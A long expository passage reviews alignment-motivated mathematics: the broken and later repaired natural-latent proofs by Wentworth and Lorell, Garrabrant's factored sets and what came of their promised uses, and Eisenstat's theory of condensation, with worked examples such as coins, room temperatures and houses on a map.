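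1. Dilute the latent by replacing it with a constant most of the time. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so if the claim holds for very small errors, it holds for large ones too.
2. When the errors are very small, use a Taylor expansion to replace each KL divergence D(P‖Q) with 2Σ(√P − √Q)². This is a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance.
3. Hellinger distances obey the triangle inequality, which KL divergences don't. Three moves of length √ε take you at most 3√ε from where you started, and squaring this gives 9ε.

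The rest of the proof took the best latent obtainable this way and merged any of its values that gave the same predictions about one of the observables. Wentworth and Lorell expected to build basically all their later work on the result.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood began studying the proof to gain experience and improve the bound. They found the flaw after about 20 hours, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). The Taylor expansion in step 2 is accurate only if P and Q are close relative to their size. Diluting the latent shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If P gives an event a probability of one in a million and Q gives it one in a trillion, the KL divergence is more than six times what the expansion predicts, and the same would be true if both probabilities were a billion times smaller.

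Gillen and Harwood also found a counterexample to the claim itself, in which the error grew by a factor of more than ten. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it to show that the error can grow without limit. These cases put nearly all the probability on one outcome, and one version gave other outcomes probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests and attributed them to rounding error. Gillen and Harwood did the same at first, and needed arbitrary-precision software to confirm that the counterexamples were real.

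In running updates under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell first said that the flaw was not obviously fatal, but they soon put the probability that it was fatal to a large part of their theory above 80%. The damage was smaller than that. Theorems 1 and 2 don't use the resampling step, and the four-line proof in the previous section still holds. Wentworth and Lorell did lose their reason to think that deterministic latents were general enough.

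### A repair with a different measure

In October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the resampling claim using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares P and Q with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

If someone flips a fair coin to choose between distributions P and Q, then shows you one sample from the chosen one, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average number of bits you learn about which they chose, so it is never more than 1. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the geometric argument works without a Taylor expansion. The resampled latent satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, and its other redundancy error and its mediation error are each at most five times the sum of the original latent's three errors. This result is broader than the failed claim, which didn't cover mediation.

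However, the proof no longer bounds KL divergence. Two distributions can have a small Jensen–Shannon divergence and a large KL divergence if an event is rare under one and practically impossible under the other. Theorems 1 and 2 are stated in terms of entropy and mutual information, so the new bound can't be inserted directly into them. Lorell was unsure whether to convert the rest of the theory, and wanted a more principled reason for choosing any particular measure. The April bounty, which was about KL errors, also remained open.

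The new measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, also doesn't solve the problem of agents that almost agree. It puts Alice and Bob nearly 1 bit apart in the million-bit example, which is the maximum. But suppose instead that Bob is certain the line is broken and Alice gives it one chance in a thousand of working. The divergence is then only 0.0005 bits, but the latent that equals the message when the line works and is blank otherwise carries about 1,000 bits on average under Alice's beliefs. She can't get any of those bits from Bob's latent, which is empty.

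### Where the two bounties stand

By January 2026, Gillen and Harwood had almost proved the April conjecture for two binary variables that each take both values equally often. In that case, the best deterministic latent has at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. Tens of hours of automated searches over other small cases found no higher ratio. Gillen and Harwood had no good leads on a general proof, but thought an automated theorem prover might find a proof in the next year or two.

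Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell published a proof after about a month of experimenting with language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic natural latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. He and others have since reduced this factor to 96 and extended the result to more than two observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

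A bound of 96 is still too loose for most uses. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.96 bits. That guarantee is useless for a yes-or-no concept, which carries at most 1 bit, even if entropies in a real network could be measured exactly. If C were 2, the error would be at most 0.02 bits. Lorell expects the true value of C to be between 2 and 5. A contributor has shown that it is at least 1.948, so the numerical searches had slightly underestimated the worst case.

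The theorem bounds the total error because a natural stronger version, in which the mediation error doesn't rise at all, is false. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a slightly noisy copy of it. A stochastic latent can reveal X₁ one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, which slightly reduces the mediation error and introduces a small redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't randomize in this way, so to reduce the mediation error by as much, it needs a redundancy error at least a hundred times as large.

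The conjecture behind the May bounty is false if the errors may grow only by a fixed factor. In a counterexample by Grisha Pochuev, X₁ is a long random string and X₂ is usually a copy of it, but is blank with a small probability ε. Each bit of the string is a redundant latent to within ε bits. When X₂ is blank, a latent that contains all of these bits can either keep the string or record the blank. Keeping the string gives an error of ε times the string's length, because the string can't be recovered from X₂. Recording the blank gives an error of roughly ε log₂(1/ε), because the blank can't be inferred from X₁. If ε is one in a million, this second error is about 20 times ε, and the multiple grows as ε shrinks. It grows slowly, so a weaker version of the conjecture could still be true.

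### How far to trust the proofs

The faulty proof stood for about eight weeks. Readers congratulated Wentworth and Lorell on it, and one who posted a summary had read only the recap. The error came to light because two people happened to want to learn the method, one of them with funding from ARIA, a British government research agency. In a field this small, a long proof on a forum may have had no careful reader except its authors, so it should count as provisional until someone else reports having worked through it. Journal referees miss errors too, but editors at least ask them to check. Wentworth and Lorell checked the objection promptly and in public, and *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now opens with a notice that the proof is invalid and a link to the new one.

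The Lean proof is much more secure. The main risk with a machine-written proof is that it proves something subtly different from what was intended. But another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean independently and by hand, and Lorell's proof also establishes that version with a little connecting code. Mathematicians don't yet understand why the result is true, however. Lorell considers the argument too ugly to present in prose, and he is still looking for a simpler proof that shows how to construct the deterministic latent.

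## What do factored sets prove, and which of their promised uses have followed?

The main result on factored sets is a theorem that Garrabrant proved for finite sets in 2021. Unlike the resampling claim, it still holds, and others have since proved more general versions. The theorem extends a standard result about causal graphs to cases where some variables are exact functions of others, as a coarse description is of a detailed one. Most of the uses Garrabrant suggested for it have not followed.

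### Where causal graphs break down

A causal graph is a Bayes net whose arrows stand for causes. Given the graph, you can read off which variables should be independent by a rule called d-separation. The rule looks at every path between two variables and asks whether something blocks it. Each step along a path has one of three shapes:

- In a chain, smoking leaves tar in the lungs and the tar causes cancer. Once you know how much tar there is, smoking tells you nothing more about cancer, so knowing the middle variable blocks the path.
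- In a fork, hot weather causes both sunburn and ice cream sales. Knowing the temperature blocks the path between them.
- In a collider, rain and a sprinkler both make a lawn wet. This path starts out blocked, because rain tells you nothing about the sprinkler. But if you know the lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely, so knowing the middle variable opens the path.

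Two variables are d-separated, given whatever else you know, if every path between them is blocked. They are then independent in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If they aren't d-separated, they are dependent in at least one such distribution.

Pearl's method for inferring a graph from data relies on two conditions. The Markov condition requires every d-separation in the graph to appear as an independence in the data. Faithfulness, conversely, requires every independence in the data to match a d-separation in the graph. In December 2024, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and four co-authors published a paper on factored space models, which generalize factored sets. The paper uses a vector, its mean and a noisy copy of the mean to illustrate how the two conditions can fail to hold together when one variable is an exact function of another.

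Suppose the vector is a list of the temperatures in 100 rooms, and the noisy copy is the reading on a slightly unreliable meter that measures their average. Once you know the average, learning the list doesn't help you predict the reading any better. Learning the average doesn't help if you already know the list, because you can calculate the average from it.

No causal graph is faithful to both facts. In a faithful graph, two variables joined by an arrow remain dependent whatever other variables are conditioned on. But the display is independent of the list given the average, and independent of the average given the list, so no arrow can join it to either. The display would then have no arrows, which would imply that the meter's reading is unrelated to the temperature. A graph with an arrow from the list to the average and another from the average to the display satisfies the Markov condition,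 but it does not imply that the display and the average are independent given the list.

The trouble comes from a law that d-separation always obeys. Under this law, these two independences would make the display independent of the list and the average together. In MIRI's talk, Garrabrant argued that the law is undesirable because it fails when some variables determine others. Factored sets don't obey it, but they do obey the other standard laws of d-separation.

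### Factors, histories and time

Two coin tosses have four possible outcomes, or worlds, and every way of sorting these worlds into groups counts as a variable. Three variables divide the worlds into two pairs: the first coin, the second coin, and whether the coins match. A factorization is a collection of variables such that every combination of their values picks out exactly one world. The two coins form a factorization. So do the first coin and whether the coins match, because together they determine the second coin. A factored set is a set of worlds with one factorization chosen, and the variables in that factorization are its factors.

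A set of four worlds has four factorizations. Three are the possible pairs of these variables, and the fourth is a single factor that distinguishes all four worlds. Six worlds have 61 factorizations and eight have 1,681, but a set whose size is a prime number has only one. Garrabrant was amazed to find these counts missing from the online catalogue that mathematicians use to look up number sequences, because factorization seemed so basic to him.

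The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. If the two coins are the factors, the first coin's history is {first coin} and the match's history is {first coin, second coin}. Two variables are structurally independent, or orthogonal, if their histories share no factors. The coins are therefore structurally independent, but neither is structurally independent of the match. One variable is before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's, so each coin is before the match.

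Garrabrant compares a history to an event's past light cone in physics, which contains everything that could have influenced the event. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells where each cell lives or dies at each step depending on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the cells at the start. A cell's history is a block of nine starting cells after one step and 25 after two. Two cells whose blocks don't overlap are structurally independent.

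The same definitions apply across levels of abstraction. If X is a function of Y, any factors that determine Y also determine X, so X's history is contained in Y's. A coarse description can therefore never come later than the fine one, though it doesn't have to come earlier. For example, the average temperature of a set of rooms depends on every room, so it has the same history as the full list of room temperatures.

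Conditioning can make independent variables dependent. If we learn that the two coins match, only two worlds remain, and each coin now reveals the other. Garrabrant therefore puts two requirements on a conditional history. Its factors must determine the variable in the remaining worlds, and any surviving combination of their values must be able to occur with any surviving combination of the other factors' values. The first coin alone fails the second requirement, because heads on the first coin can no longer occur with tails on the second. Each coin's conditional history must therefore include both coins, so the coins are not structurally independent given the match, just as rain and the sprinkler are not independent given a wet lawn.

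A factored set solves the problem with the meter. The factors are the 100 temperatures, which for simplicity vary independently, and the meter's random error. Given the average, the list depends only on the temperatures and the display depends only on the error, so they are structurally independent. Given the list, the average is constant, so its conditional history is empty and shares no factors with the display's. Both independences therefore hold, even though the display still depends on the temperature.

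### The fundamental theorem

A distribution factorizes over a factored set if the factors are statistically independent. The probability of a world s is then the product of the probabilities of its values on each factor:

P(s) = P(s₁) × P(s₂) × … × P(sₙ).

Garrabrant's fundamental theorem is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are statistically independent given Z in every distribution that factorizes over the set.

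One direction is easy to prove. If X and Y depend on separate factors and the factors are independent, then X and Y are independent. X and Y remain independent after we learn the value of Z, because the separation requirement keeps the two groups of factors independent.

The two coins show why the other direction holds. Let the first coin land heads with probability p and the second with probability q. The probability of a match is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the probability of a match with heads on the first coin is pq. If the first coin and the match were independent in every distribution, this equation would hold for all p and q:

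pq = p × (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

The right side contains a p² term, because the first coin affects both quantities in the product. The left side contains none, because the probability of a single world includes each factor's probability only once. Two different polynomials can't agree everywhere, so some values of p and q make the variables dependent. The same argument works for any two variables whose histories share a factor. Conditioning on Z makes the polynomials more complicated, and Garrabrant's proof, which he recalled took about eight pages, then relies on the fact that polynomials, like whole numbers, break down into irreducible factors in only one way.

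The theorem has to refer to every distribution because a single distribution can be misleading. The equation above does hold if q is exactly one half. The second coin is then fair, so knowing the first coin's result doesn't help you predict whether the coins will match, even though that result helps determine whether they do.

The 2024 paper proves a version of this theorem for factored space models, with the classical theorem about d-separation as a special case. You can turn a causal graph into a factored set by giving each variable its own independent source of randomness. A variable's history then consists of its own source and those of all its ancestors, so variables without a common ancestor have separate histories.

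We also have better reason to trust this theorem than we had to trust the early natural latent proofs. In the chat alongside MIRI's talk, the researcher Ramana Kumar said he was formalising the results in HOL, a proof checker like Lean. Matthias Mayer, a co-author of the 2024 paper, later redeveloped the theory in a more general setting.

### Inferring which variable came first

In practice the factors are unknown, so Garrabrant wanted to infer temporal order from data alone. Because some of the relevant facts may be hidden, he considers all factored sets, of any size, rather than only factorizations of the set of observed outcomes. Each is paired with a function that maps its worlds to the observed outcomes. A factored set is a model of the data if its structural independences match the statistical independences in the data. If X is before Y in every such model, Garrabrant infers that X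 is before Y.

For example, suppose an experiment produces two bits, X and Y. X XOR Y is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

| | Y is 0 | Y is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X is 0 | 1% (bits equal) | 9% (bits differ) |
| X is 1 | 81% (bits differ) | 9% (bits equal) |

X and Y are dependent, since X is 0 in 10% of all cases but in only about 1% of the cases where Y is 0. We can't determine from a causal graph with just these two variables whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both.

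But Garrabrant's method also counts X XOR Y as a variable. Call it Z. Z is 0 in 10% of the cases where X is 0 and in 10% of the cases where X is 1, so X and Z are independent. The temporal order follows in three steps, where h(X) stands for the history of X:

1. X and Z are independent, so h(X) and h(Z) share no factor.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(Z). None of them is in h(Z), so they are all in h(Y).
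3. Z varies, so h(Z) contains at least one factor. X and Y together determine Z, so this factor must be in h(X) or h(Y), and it isn't in h(X). It is therefore a factor of Y that X lacks, which makes h(Y) strictly larger than h(X).

So X is before Y in every model. Z is also before Y, by the same argument, which makes X and Z the basic variables and Y the derived one.

This conclusion is close to one that Pearl's theory can reach. If someone thinks of adding Z to the graph, the pattern of dependence makes Y a collider between X and Z, which rules out Y as a cause of X. Statisticians can also find a causal direction from two numerical variables, for instance by checking whether the errors in predicting Y from X are independent of X. Factored sets have the advantage that nobody has to think of Z, because they include every possible variable from the start.

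### Coincidences and fair coins

One sceptical reader wrote a short program that first sets Y to 1 with probability 18%. It then sets X to 1 half the time if Y is 1, and in 81 cases out of 82 if Y is 0. This produces exactly the probabilities in the table. Y causes X here in the ordinary sense, but Garrabrant's method puts X before Y.

The reply is that the program relies on a coincidence. If X and Z are separate ingredients of Y, they are independent whatever their probabilities. If the program picks Y first, they are independent only if its probabilities match exactly. Such programs are infinitely rare among those that pick Y first. Garrabrant's method therefore assumes that independences in the data are not accidents, as Pearl's does when it assumes faithfulness.

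This is a reasonable reply if you know the probabilities exactly, but real data only provide estimates. Suppose you change the program so that X is 1 in 60% of the cases where Y is 1, instead of 50%. Z is then 0 in 12.2% of the cases where X is 0 and in 11.8% of the cases where X is 1. You would need hundreds of thousands of observations to detect such a small difference reliably, and with fewer you would probably conclude that X comes before Y. If you count every possible variable, many pairs will also look independent by chance, because ten outcomes give 115,975 variables and almost seven billion pairs to test.

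Some exact matches follow from how the variables are defined. Another reader suggested taking X as "above median height" and Y as "above median age". Each is true of half the population by definition, so X and Y are each independent of X XOR Y, however strongly height and age are related. By the argument above, X would have to be before Y and Y before X, so no factored set fits these data.

The difficulty arises because structural independence obeys a law that probabilistic independence doesn't. If one variable is structurally independent of each of two others, it is also structurally independent of the pair. Garrabrant acknowledged in 2021 that his theory therefore has no reasonable way to handle four equally likely outcomes. Even one fair bit causes the problem. In the machine that prints coloured digits, suppose that 0 and 1 are equally common but blue is more common than green. Colour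 is then independent of the digit, and also of whether the symbol is grue. But the digit and grue together determine colour, so colour's history would have to be empty, which is impossible for a variable that varies. Swapping the digit and grue also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they give no reason to treat the digit as the more basic concept. The method can recover the ordinary concepts only if both colour and digit are biased.

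Another objection is that "before" doesn't always mean causally before. Suppose Alice looks inside three envelopes and Bob looks inside ten, including Alice's three. What Alice knows is before what Bob knows, because it depends on fewer factors. This is true whether Alice told Bob about her three, Bob told Alice, or they never spoke. Paul Christiano, who had worked on training AI from human feedback, thought history was the most natural way to recover something like causal structure in these models. But he agreed it wasn't quite right to call the relation between Alice's knowledge and Bob's causal.

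Errors can restore part of the ordinary meaning of "before". If Alice sometimes misreads a number, her misreadings are an extra factor. They affect what Bob knows if he learned the numbers from her, but not if he looked for himself, so her reading comes before his knowledge only in the first case. Garrabrant holds that a variable is only the information it carries. If Alice's reading always matches the envelopes' contents, the two are a single variable, so one can't come before the other. He considered this the deepest disagreement between his theory and Pearl's. His view suits a theory in which a coarse description is just another variable, but it gives up the distinction people often want between a fact and a perfect record of it.

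### What happened to the 2021 list

In August 2021, Garrabrant listed possible applications of MIRI's finite factored sets under three headings: inference, infinity and embedded agency. Little follow-up work has appeared. In July 2026, the LessWrong forum's index of posts on the subject had 29 entries, with 15 from 2021, two from 2025 and none from 2026. Most of the later posts are explanations, questions or extensions of the mathematics, and no title indicates a working algorithm or an experiment.

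**Inference.** Garrabrant's most basic question was whether a computer can always decide, from a list of independences, if one variable must come before another. There are infinitely many possible models, since a model can contain any amount of hidden detail. Searching them can turn up a counterexample, but it can't show that the order holds in every model unless there is a limit on how large a model you need to check. He suggested looking for such a limit, or searching automatically for proofs like the three-step one above. He also wanted a fast method, and I see no sign in the index's later titles that anyone has found one. The question is precise and purely combinatorial, so it might suit the language models that Lorell used for his Lean proof.

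He also hoped to infer time from data without any independences. If ten hidden coins determine which of 100 outcomes occurs, the distribution over outcomes depends on only ten adjustable probabilities, while a general distribution over 100 outcomes has 99. The coins' distribution would therefore satisfy many equations that most distributions don't, and these equations could be used to learn something about the coins. The idea is attractive for messy data, where exact independence is rare, but it too seems to have remained a suggestion.

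Any practical method would also need a theory of approximation. Two variables either share a factor or they don't, so a factor that matters once in a million cases counts as much as one that matters every time. Wentworth and Lorell's bounds let you measure how far a latent falls short of being natural, but the fundamental theorem has no comparable error term, so you can't use it to draw conclusions from variables that are almost independent.

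Researchers have made the most progress on infinite sets. Garrabrant expected his theorem to extend to finitely many factors with infinitely many values each, but not to infinitely many factors. Suppose there are infinitely many independent coins. Whether they all land heads and whether they all land tails both depend on every coin, so the two shouldn't be structurally independent. But however you bias the coins, at least one of these events has probability zero, and an event with probability zero is independent of everything. So with infinitely many factors, statistical independence in every distribution doesn't imply structural independence.

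A variable's history is hard to define when there are infinitely many factors. For example, whether an infinite row of coins contains finitely many heads never depends on any single coin, since changing one coin can't turn a finite number of heads into an infinite one. If a variable's history contains only the factors you can't determine it without, this variable has an empty history and counts as structurally independent of itself. Garrabrant thought this might be desirable, because Kolmogorov's zero-one law already implies that, for independent coins, the probability of finitely many heads is either 0 or 1.

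The same LessWrong index lists the steps of the repair. An author writing as Diffractor posted a treatment of countably many factors in September 2021. Mayer reformulated the theory in July 2023, posted a counterexample for more general spaces that October, gave a definition of history that worked for those spaces three days later, and announced the fundamental theorem for them in November. He developed this work into a paper in December 2024. In the paper, the history of X given Z can vary from case to case, because different values of Z can make different factors relevant. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if their histories have no factor in common, except perhaps in cases with a total probability of zero. This condition holds exactly when the independence of the factors guarantees that X and Y are independent given Z.

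Garrabrant wanted infinite factored sets mainly to handle continuous time. Pearl's graphs depend on which variables directly cause which others, but in continuous time there is always another moment between a cause and its effect. Factored sets use whether one variable's history contains another's instead of direct causes, so Garrabrant hoped they would offer a new way to look at physics. Mayer's work removes a mathematical obstacle to this, but the physics still has to be done.

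**Conceptual inference.** The argument that colour is more basic than grue is the one that puts X before Y, so it was available from the start. It has the weakness with fair bits described above, and it doesn't show that the more basic concept is more useful. The motion of individual molecules is more basic than temperature, but people have good reasons to think in terms of temperature. Garrabrant claimed only that being basic was part of what makes a good concept. He also suggested that a coarse variable is a good abstraction of a fine one if it makes the fine one independent of everything an agent cares about. This resembles the mediation condition for natural latents, but he called the idea vague and rough and didn't develop it there.

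Garrabrant gave definitions for embedded agency that others could build on. By his definition, an agent observes an event if it can safely act as though the event is true. This requires the agent's choice to be structurally independent of the event and, if the event is false, of everything the agent cares about. For example, a driver deciding what to do at a red light can assume that the light is red, because the decision doesn't affect the light and would make no difference if the light were green.

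Two puzzles from decision theory fail these conditions in different ways. In the transparent Newcomb's problem, a predictor has filled a see-through box with money or left it empty, depending on what it expects the agent to do. The agent can see the money but hasn't observed it in Garrabrant's sense, since its choice affects whether the money is there. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. On heads, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that sees tails can't safely ignore heads, because its choice also affects the payout there. The definitions distinguish these cases but don't determine what the agent should do.

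Garrabrant's way of resolving causal loops is less complete. It treats a forecast, such as the chess player's in Filan's interview, as a coarse version of the outcome. But one variable is a coarse version of another only if it is an exact function of that other variable. A forecast that can be wrong isn't a function of the outcome, so describing real players and AI systems requires a looser relation than the theory provides.

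Garrabrant also asked when it makes sense to imagine that a variable had a different value. Suppose the two coins landed heads and tails, and you ask what would have happened if they had matched. There are two answers, because either coin could have changed. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value fixes every factor in its history. This is true of each coin but not of whether they match. A weaker version requires only that the choice between the possible changes makes no difference to anything you care about, as when you bet only on whether the coins match.

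Garrabrant wrote a longer piece about counterfactability in November 2022, his last in the index. In March of that year, Chris van Merwijk had asked on the forum what in factored sets corresponds to Pearl's "do" operator, which sets a variable to a chosen value while leaving its causes alone. Garrabrant's definition of counterfactability explains why there is no simple answer for every variable. This also limits the practical use of factored sets in work on neural networks, because intervening on a network's internal state is one of the main ways to test an account of how it works, and causal abstraction is built around such interventions.

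The 2024 paper mentions an interest in interpretability but doesn't develop a method. Factored sets suit neural networks in one respect, because everything inside a network without randomness is an exact function of its input, and Pearl's graphs handle exact functions badly. In the paper's motivating example, the position of an object in an image is a function of the pixels. David Reber asked in January 2023 whether factored sets could help with causal representation learning, the attempt to recover causal variables from raw data such as images. Answering him would require a way to find the factors from a finite sample, which is the part of the 2021 list that hasn't been delivered.

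### How people received the work

Early assessments of factored sets were favorable. Garrabrant told an audience in 2021 that he found the subject about as exciting as logical induction, MIRI's earlier theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. That year, MIRI described factored sets as one of its largest results. LessWrong's curators thought, as best they understood it, that the framework substantively improved on Pearl's, and Rohin Shah gave a whole issue of his newsletter to it in September.

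Few people went on to use the theory of factored sets. *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* (Kehrenberg, 2022) noted how little anyone else had written about it, and set out to rebuild some textbook causal graphs as factored sets. The structure of each example was known in advance, so the exercise tested whether factored sets could describe familiar cases and did not use their more distinctive features. Another reader, who had thought about factored sets for a year or two, still kept going back to Pearl's diagrams. He wasn't sure why, but suspected that the combinatorial presentation was part of the reason.

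Garrabrant cared more about modelling agents than about inference from data, so the lack of an algorithm damages his aims less than it damages any hope of reading concepts out of an AI. But a modelling language also needs users, and few people have adopted factored sets in place of causal graphs.

When MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team in June 2024, the reason it gave was a shortage of time, not a fault in the mathematics. Three years of follow-up work on factored sets fit that assessment fairly well, since the theory had become more general without coming much closer to a use. But so few people worked on it that this record is weak evidence of what a larger effort could have achieved.

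The factored space paper appeared six months after the team left, and is Garrabrant's main later contribution to the subject. Mayer posted his own paper on the forum in July 2025. Eisenstat turned to condensation, a different theory of how to divide information into latents.

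## What does the theory of condensation add?

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has the same aim as natural latents: to establish when two minds that model the same data must arrive at matching concepts. Eisenstat, a co-author of the 2024 factored space paper, published the theory in 2025. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems deal with one latent at a time, whereas condensation deals with a whole system of latents, so there can be separate latents for what is true of animals in general, of dogs, and of one particular dog.

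### A library with short answers

Abram Demski introduced the theory to a wider audience in *Condensation* (2025), starting from ordinary compression. Claude Shannon's information theory is about how briefly you can record data if you will later need to reproduce all of it. The best codes mix everything together, so you have to decompress the whole file to look up a single fact, such as when a starling last appeared in a diary of the birds at a feeder.

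Condensation measures how much you have to read to answer a question. Demski pictures an information desk with a set of notebooks, each tagged with one or more of the questions visitors may ask. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The measure is the total length of the notebooks fetched. It ignores how much shelf space the whole set takes up and how much thinking the clerk has to do.

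Fluid mechanics and population dynamics, for example, both use differential equations. If the notebook for each subject explains them, a visitor who asks about both subjects has to wait for the same explanation twice. A third notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids the duplication. Merging everything into one notebook would avoid it too, but would give anyone with a single question material they don't need. The most efficient library therefore puts whatever several answers share in a separate notebook, and this shared material is roughly what a concept is. If visitors asked only one question at a time, the library would have no reason to separate it out.

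### The conditioned score

In the mathematical version, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latents. A latent variable model has one latent, Λ(S), for every non-empty set S of observables, and Λ(S) contributes to exactly the observables in S. Most of these latents are usually constant, so you can ignore them. The latents that contribute to an observable must together determine it.

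To answer a question about a set A of observables, you read every latent that contributes to at least one of them. The conditioned score adds up what they cost:

score(A) = Σ H( Λ(S) | all Λ(T) where T contains S and more ),

where the sum covers every S that overlaps A. Each latent costs only what it adds to the more general latents above it. This is reasonable because you always read those too, just as the clerk always fetches the notebook on differential equations along with the one on fluid mechanics. Eisenstat also defines a simple score, which charges each latent's full entropy.

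The score for A can't be lower than H(A), the joint entropy of the observables in A, because the latents you read have to determine those observables. If the score equals H(A) for every A, the model is a perfect condensation.

### Thirty-six houses

Suppose a map shows four towns of nine houses each, with two towns in each of two regions. It takes 10 bits to specify where a region is, 6 bits to place a town within its region and 4 bits to place a house within its town. Any house's coordinates determine its town and region. One house then has an entropy of 20 bits, and the whole map has an entropy of 2 × 10 + 4 × 6 + 36 × 4 = 188 bits.

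An autoregressive model generates the houses one at a time, using all the earlier houses to predict the next, as a language model does with words. A single-latent model turns one random input into the whole map, as many image generators do. A structured model has separate latents for regions, towns and individual houses. Their scores, in bits, are as follows:

| Question | Minimum | Autoregressive | Single latent | Structured |
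|---|---|---|---|---|
| First house | 20 | 20 | 188 | 20 |
| Last house | 20 | 188 | 188 | 20 |
| First town (nine houses) | 52 | 52 | 188 | 52 |
| Whole map | 188 | 188 | 188 | 188 |

The three models make identical predictions and compress the whole map equally well. The conditioned score gives a reason to prefer the structured model, because only that model reaches the minimum for every question.

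Real clusters are less tidy. If the houses were dots scattered around blurred centres, one dot would give only an estimate of its centre. Suppose also that all the clusters had the same shape, which could be round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. You could learn little about the shape from a single dot, but you would still have to read the shape to answer a question about that dot. This could waste up to 1.58 bits, the entropy of a choice between three equally likely options. As long as the latents fit the structure of the hierarchy, the waste on any question is how uncertain you would still be about the latents you read if you knew only the answer.

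### When two good libraries must agree

Eisenstat proved that a latent variable model is a perfect condensation exactly when it meets two conditions. First, you must be able to work out each latent from any single observable it contributes to. This is redundancy, applied to every latent over its own set of observables. Second, the latents must fit a Bayes net whose arrows run from more general latents to more specific ones.

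The bag of coins from earlier sections fails the first condition if each observable is a single flip. If the kind of coin is a shared latent, answering a question about one flip takes 1.47 bits, although the answer contains only 1 bit. Without that latent, answering a question about two flips takes 2 bits, although the answer contains only 1.68. If each observable is a batch of nine flips, sharing the kind of coin wastes at most 0.005 bits on any question.

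Demski points out that some data can't be condensed well. A simple example is the previous section's two coins and whether they match, if both coins are fair. Any two of these three facts are independent, so no pair has shared information to put in a common notebook. But any two determine the third, so three separate notebooks use 3 bits to convey 2 bits of information. A better library has one notebook for each coin and also tags both with the match, so it wastes a bit only when someone asks about the match alone. A library could equally well have notebooks for the first coin and the match, so two good librarians might choose different concepts.

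Two perfect condensations of the same data must agree in the sense that their corresponding cones determine each other. The cone of a latent Λ(S) consists of Λ(S) and every more general latent above it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that individual latents match. One librarian might record a town by its distance and direction from the centre of its region, while another does the same but swaps east and west in half of the regions. Both use 6 bits for the town. Neither can read the other's town entry without knowing the region, but they agree about region and town taken together.

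Eisenstat's more general result, which he calls the objectivity theorem, covers imperfect scores. In that case, information that belongs to one concept in the first model may appear in neighbouring concepts in the second. The theorem lets you choose a somewhat larger collection of latents from the second model to include that information, and it bounds the remaining uncertainty about the first model's cone. The bound is tighter the more closely the latents obey the independences of the Bayes net. Choosing a larger collection makes the result less informative about where the concept is.

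### How natural latents fit in

Two researchers worked out the formal relationship in March 2026, at a residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad, two organisations that support alignment research. Any natural latent gives a condensation. You let the natural latent contribute to every observable, then store each observable in a latent of its own. The score for a set A is

H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ), summed over the observables Xᵢ in A.

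This score exceeds the minimum by the mediation error over A plus the uncertainty about Λ that remains once you know A. So if the mediation and redundancy errors are each at most ε, every score is within 2ε of the minimum. A natural latent is in effect a condensation with one shared concept. The result that two exact natural latents determine each other is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem for perfect scores.

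In the other direction, suppose every score is within ε of its minimum. Then for any group of observables, the bundle of all latents that contribute to at least two of them mediates between them to within ε bits. You can also recover the bundle to within ε bits from the group with any one member removed, which is a weak form of redundancy. Each bundled latent still contributes to at least one of the remaining observables, so you would read the whole bundle to answer a question about them. Because the score is within ε of its minimum, the answer leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about everything you read.

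For the 36 houses, the bundle contains the positions of both regions and all four towns, 44 bits in total. Any 35 houses reveal all of it, but one house reveals only 16 bits.

An ordinary natural latent has to be recoverable from each observable alone. A condensation provides a natural latent for a group of observables if nearly everything that some of them share is shared by the whole group. The nine houses of one town meet this condition, so the position of the region and town is a natural latent over them. The full set of 36 houses has no natural latent if each house is a separate observable. Houses in different regions have nothing in common, so only a constant could be recovered from every house, and a constant doesn't explain why neighbouring houses are close together.

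Condensation therefore handles many interlocking concepts at once and tracks which parts of the world each one is about. This is an advance for everyday concepts, which mostly come in hierarchies. But agreement holds only between cones. If a person and an AI both had perfect condensations of the same data, the person's concept of a town would be a function of the AI's town latent and everything above it. That narrows the search compared with Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee, which allows the concept to be spread across the AI's entire internal state. The search narrows less for a very specific concept at the bottom of a deep hierarchy, because its cone could be large.

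### Relaxing the conditions

Few interesting latents can be read from a single observable. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes "almost perfect" condensation, which requires only that you can recover each latent from a large enough number of the observables it contributes to. In his example, several dice have unknown biases, and each observation is the sum from rolling two of the dice. The biases are the shared latents, and they meet the conditions if each die appears in many observations and no two dice appear in nearly the same ones.

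If the latents in each of two such models contribute to clearly different sets of observables, the latents of one model should match those of the other one to one. Without that assumption, a small number of latents in one model still determine each latent in the other. Eisenstat states these results informally and leaves out the proofs. He would also like less artificial examples, and says that many choices in the definition are somewhat arbitrary.

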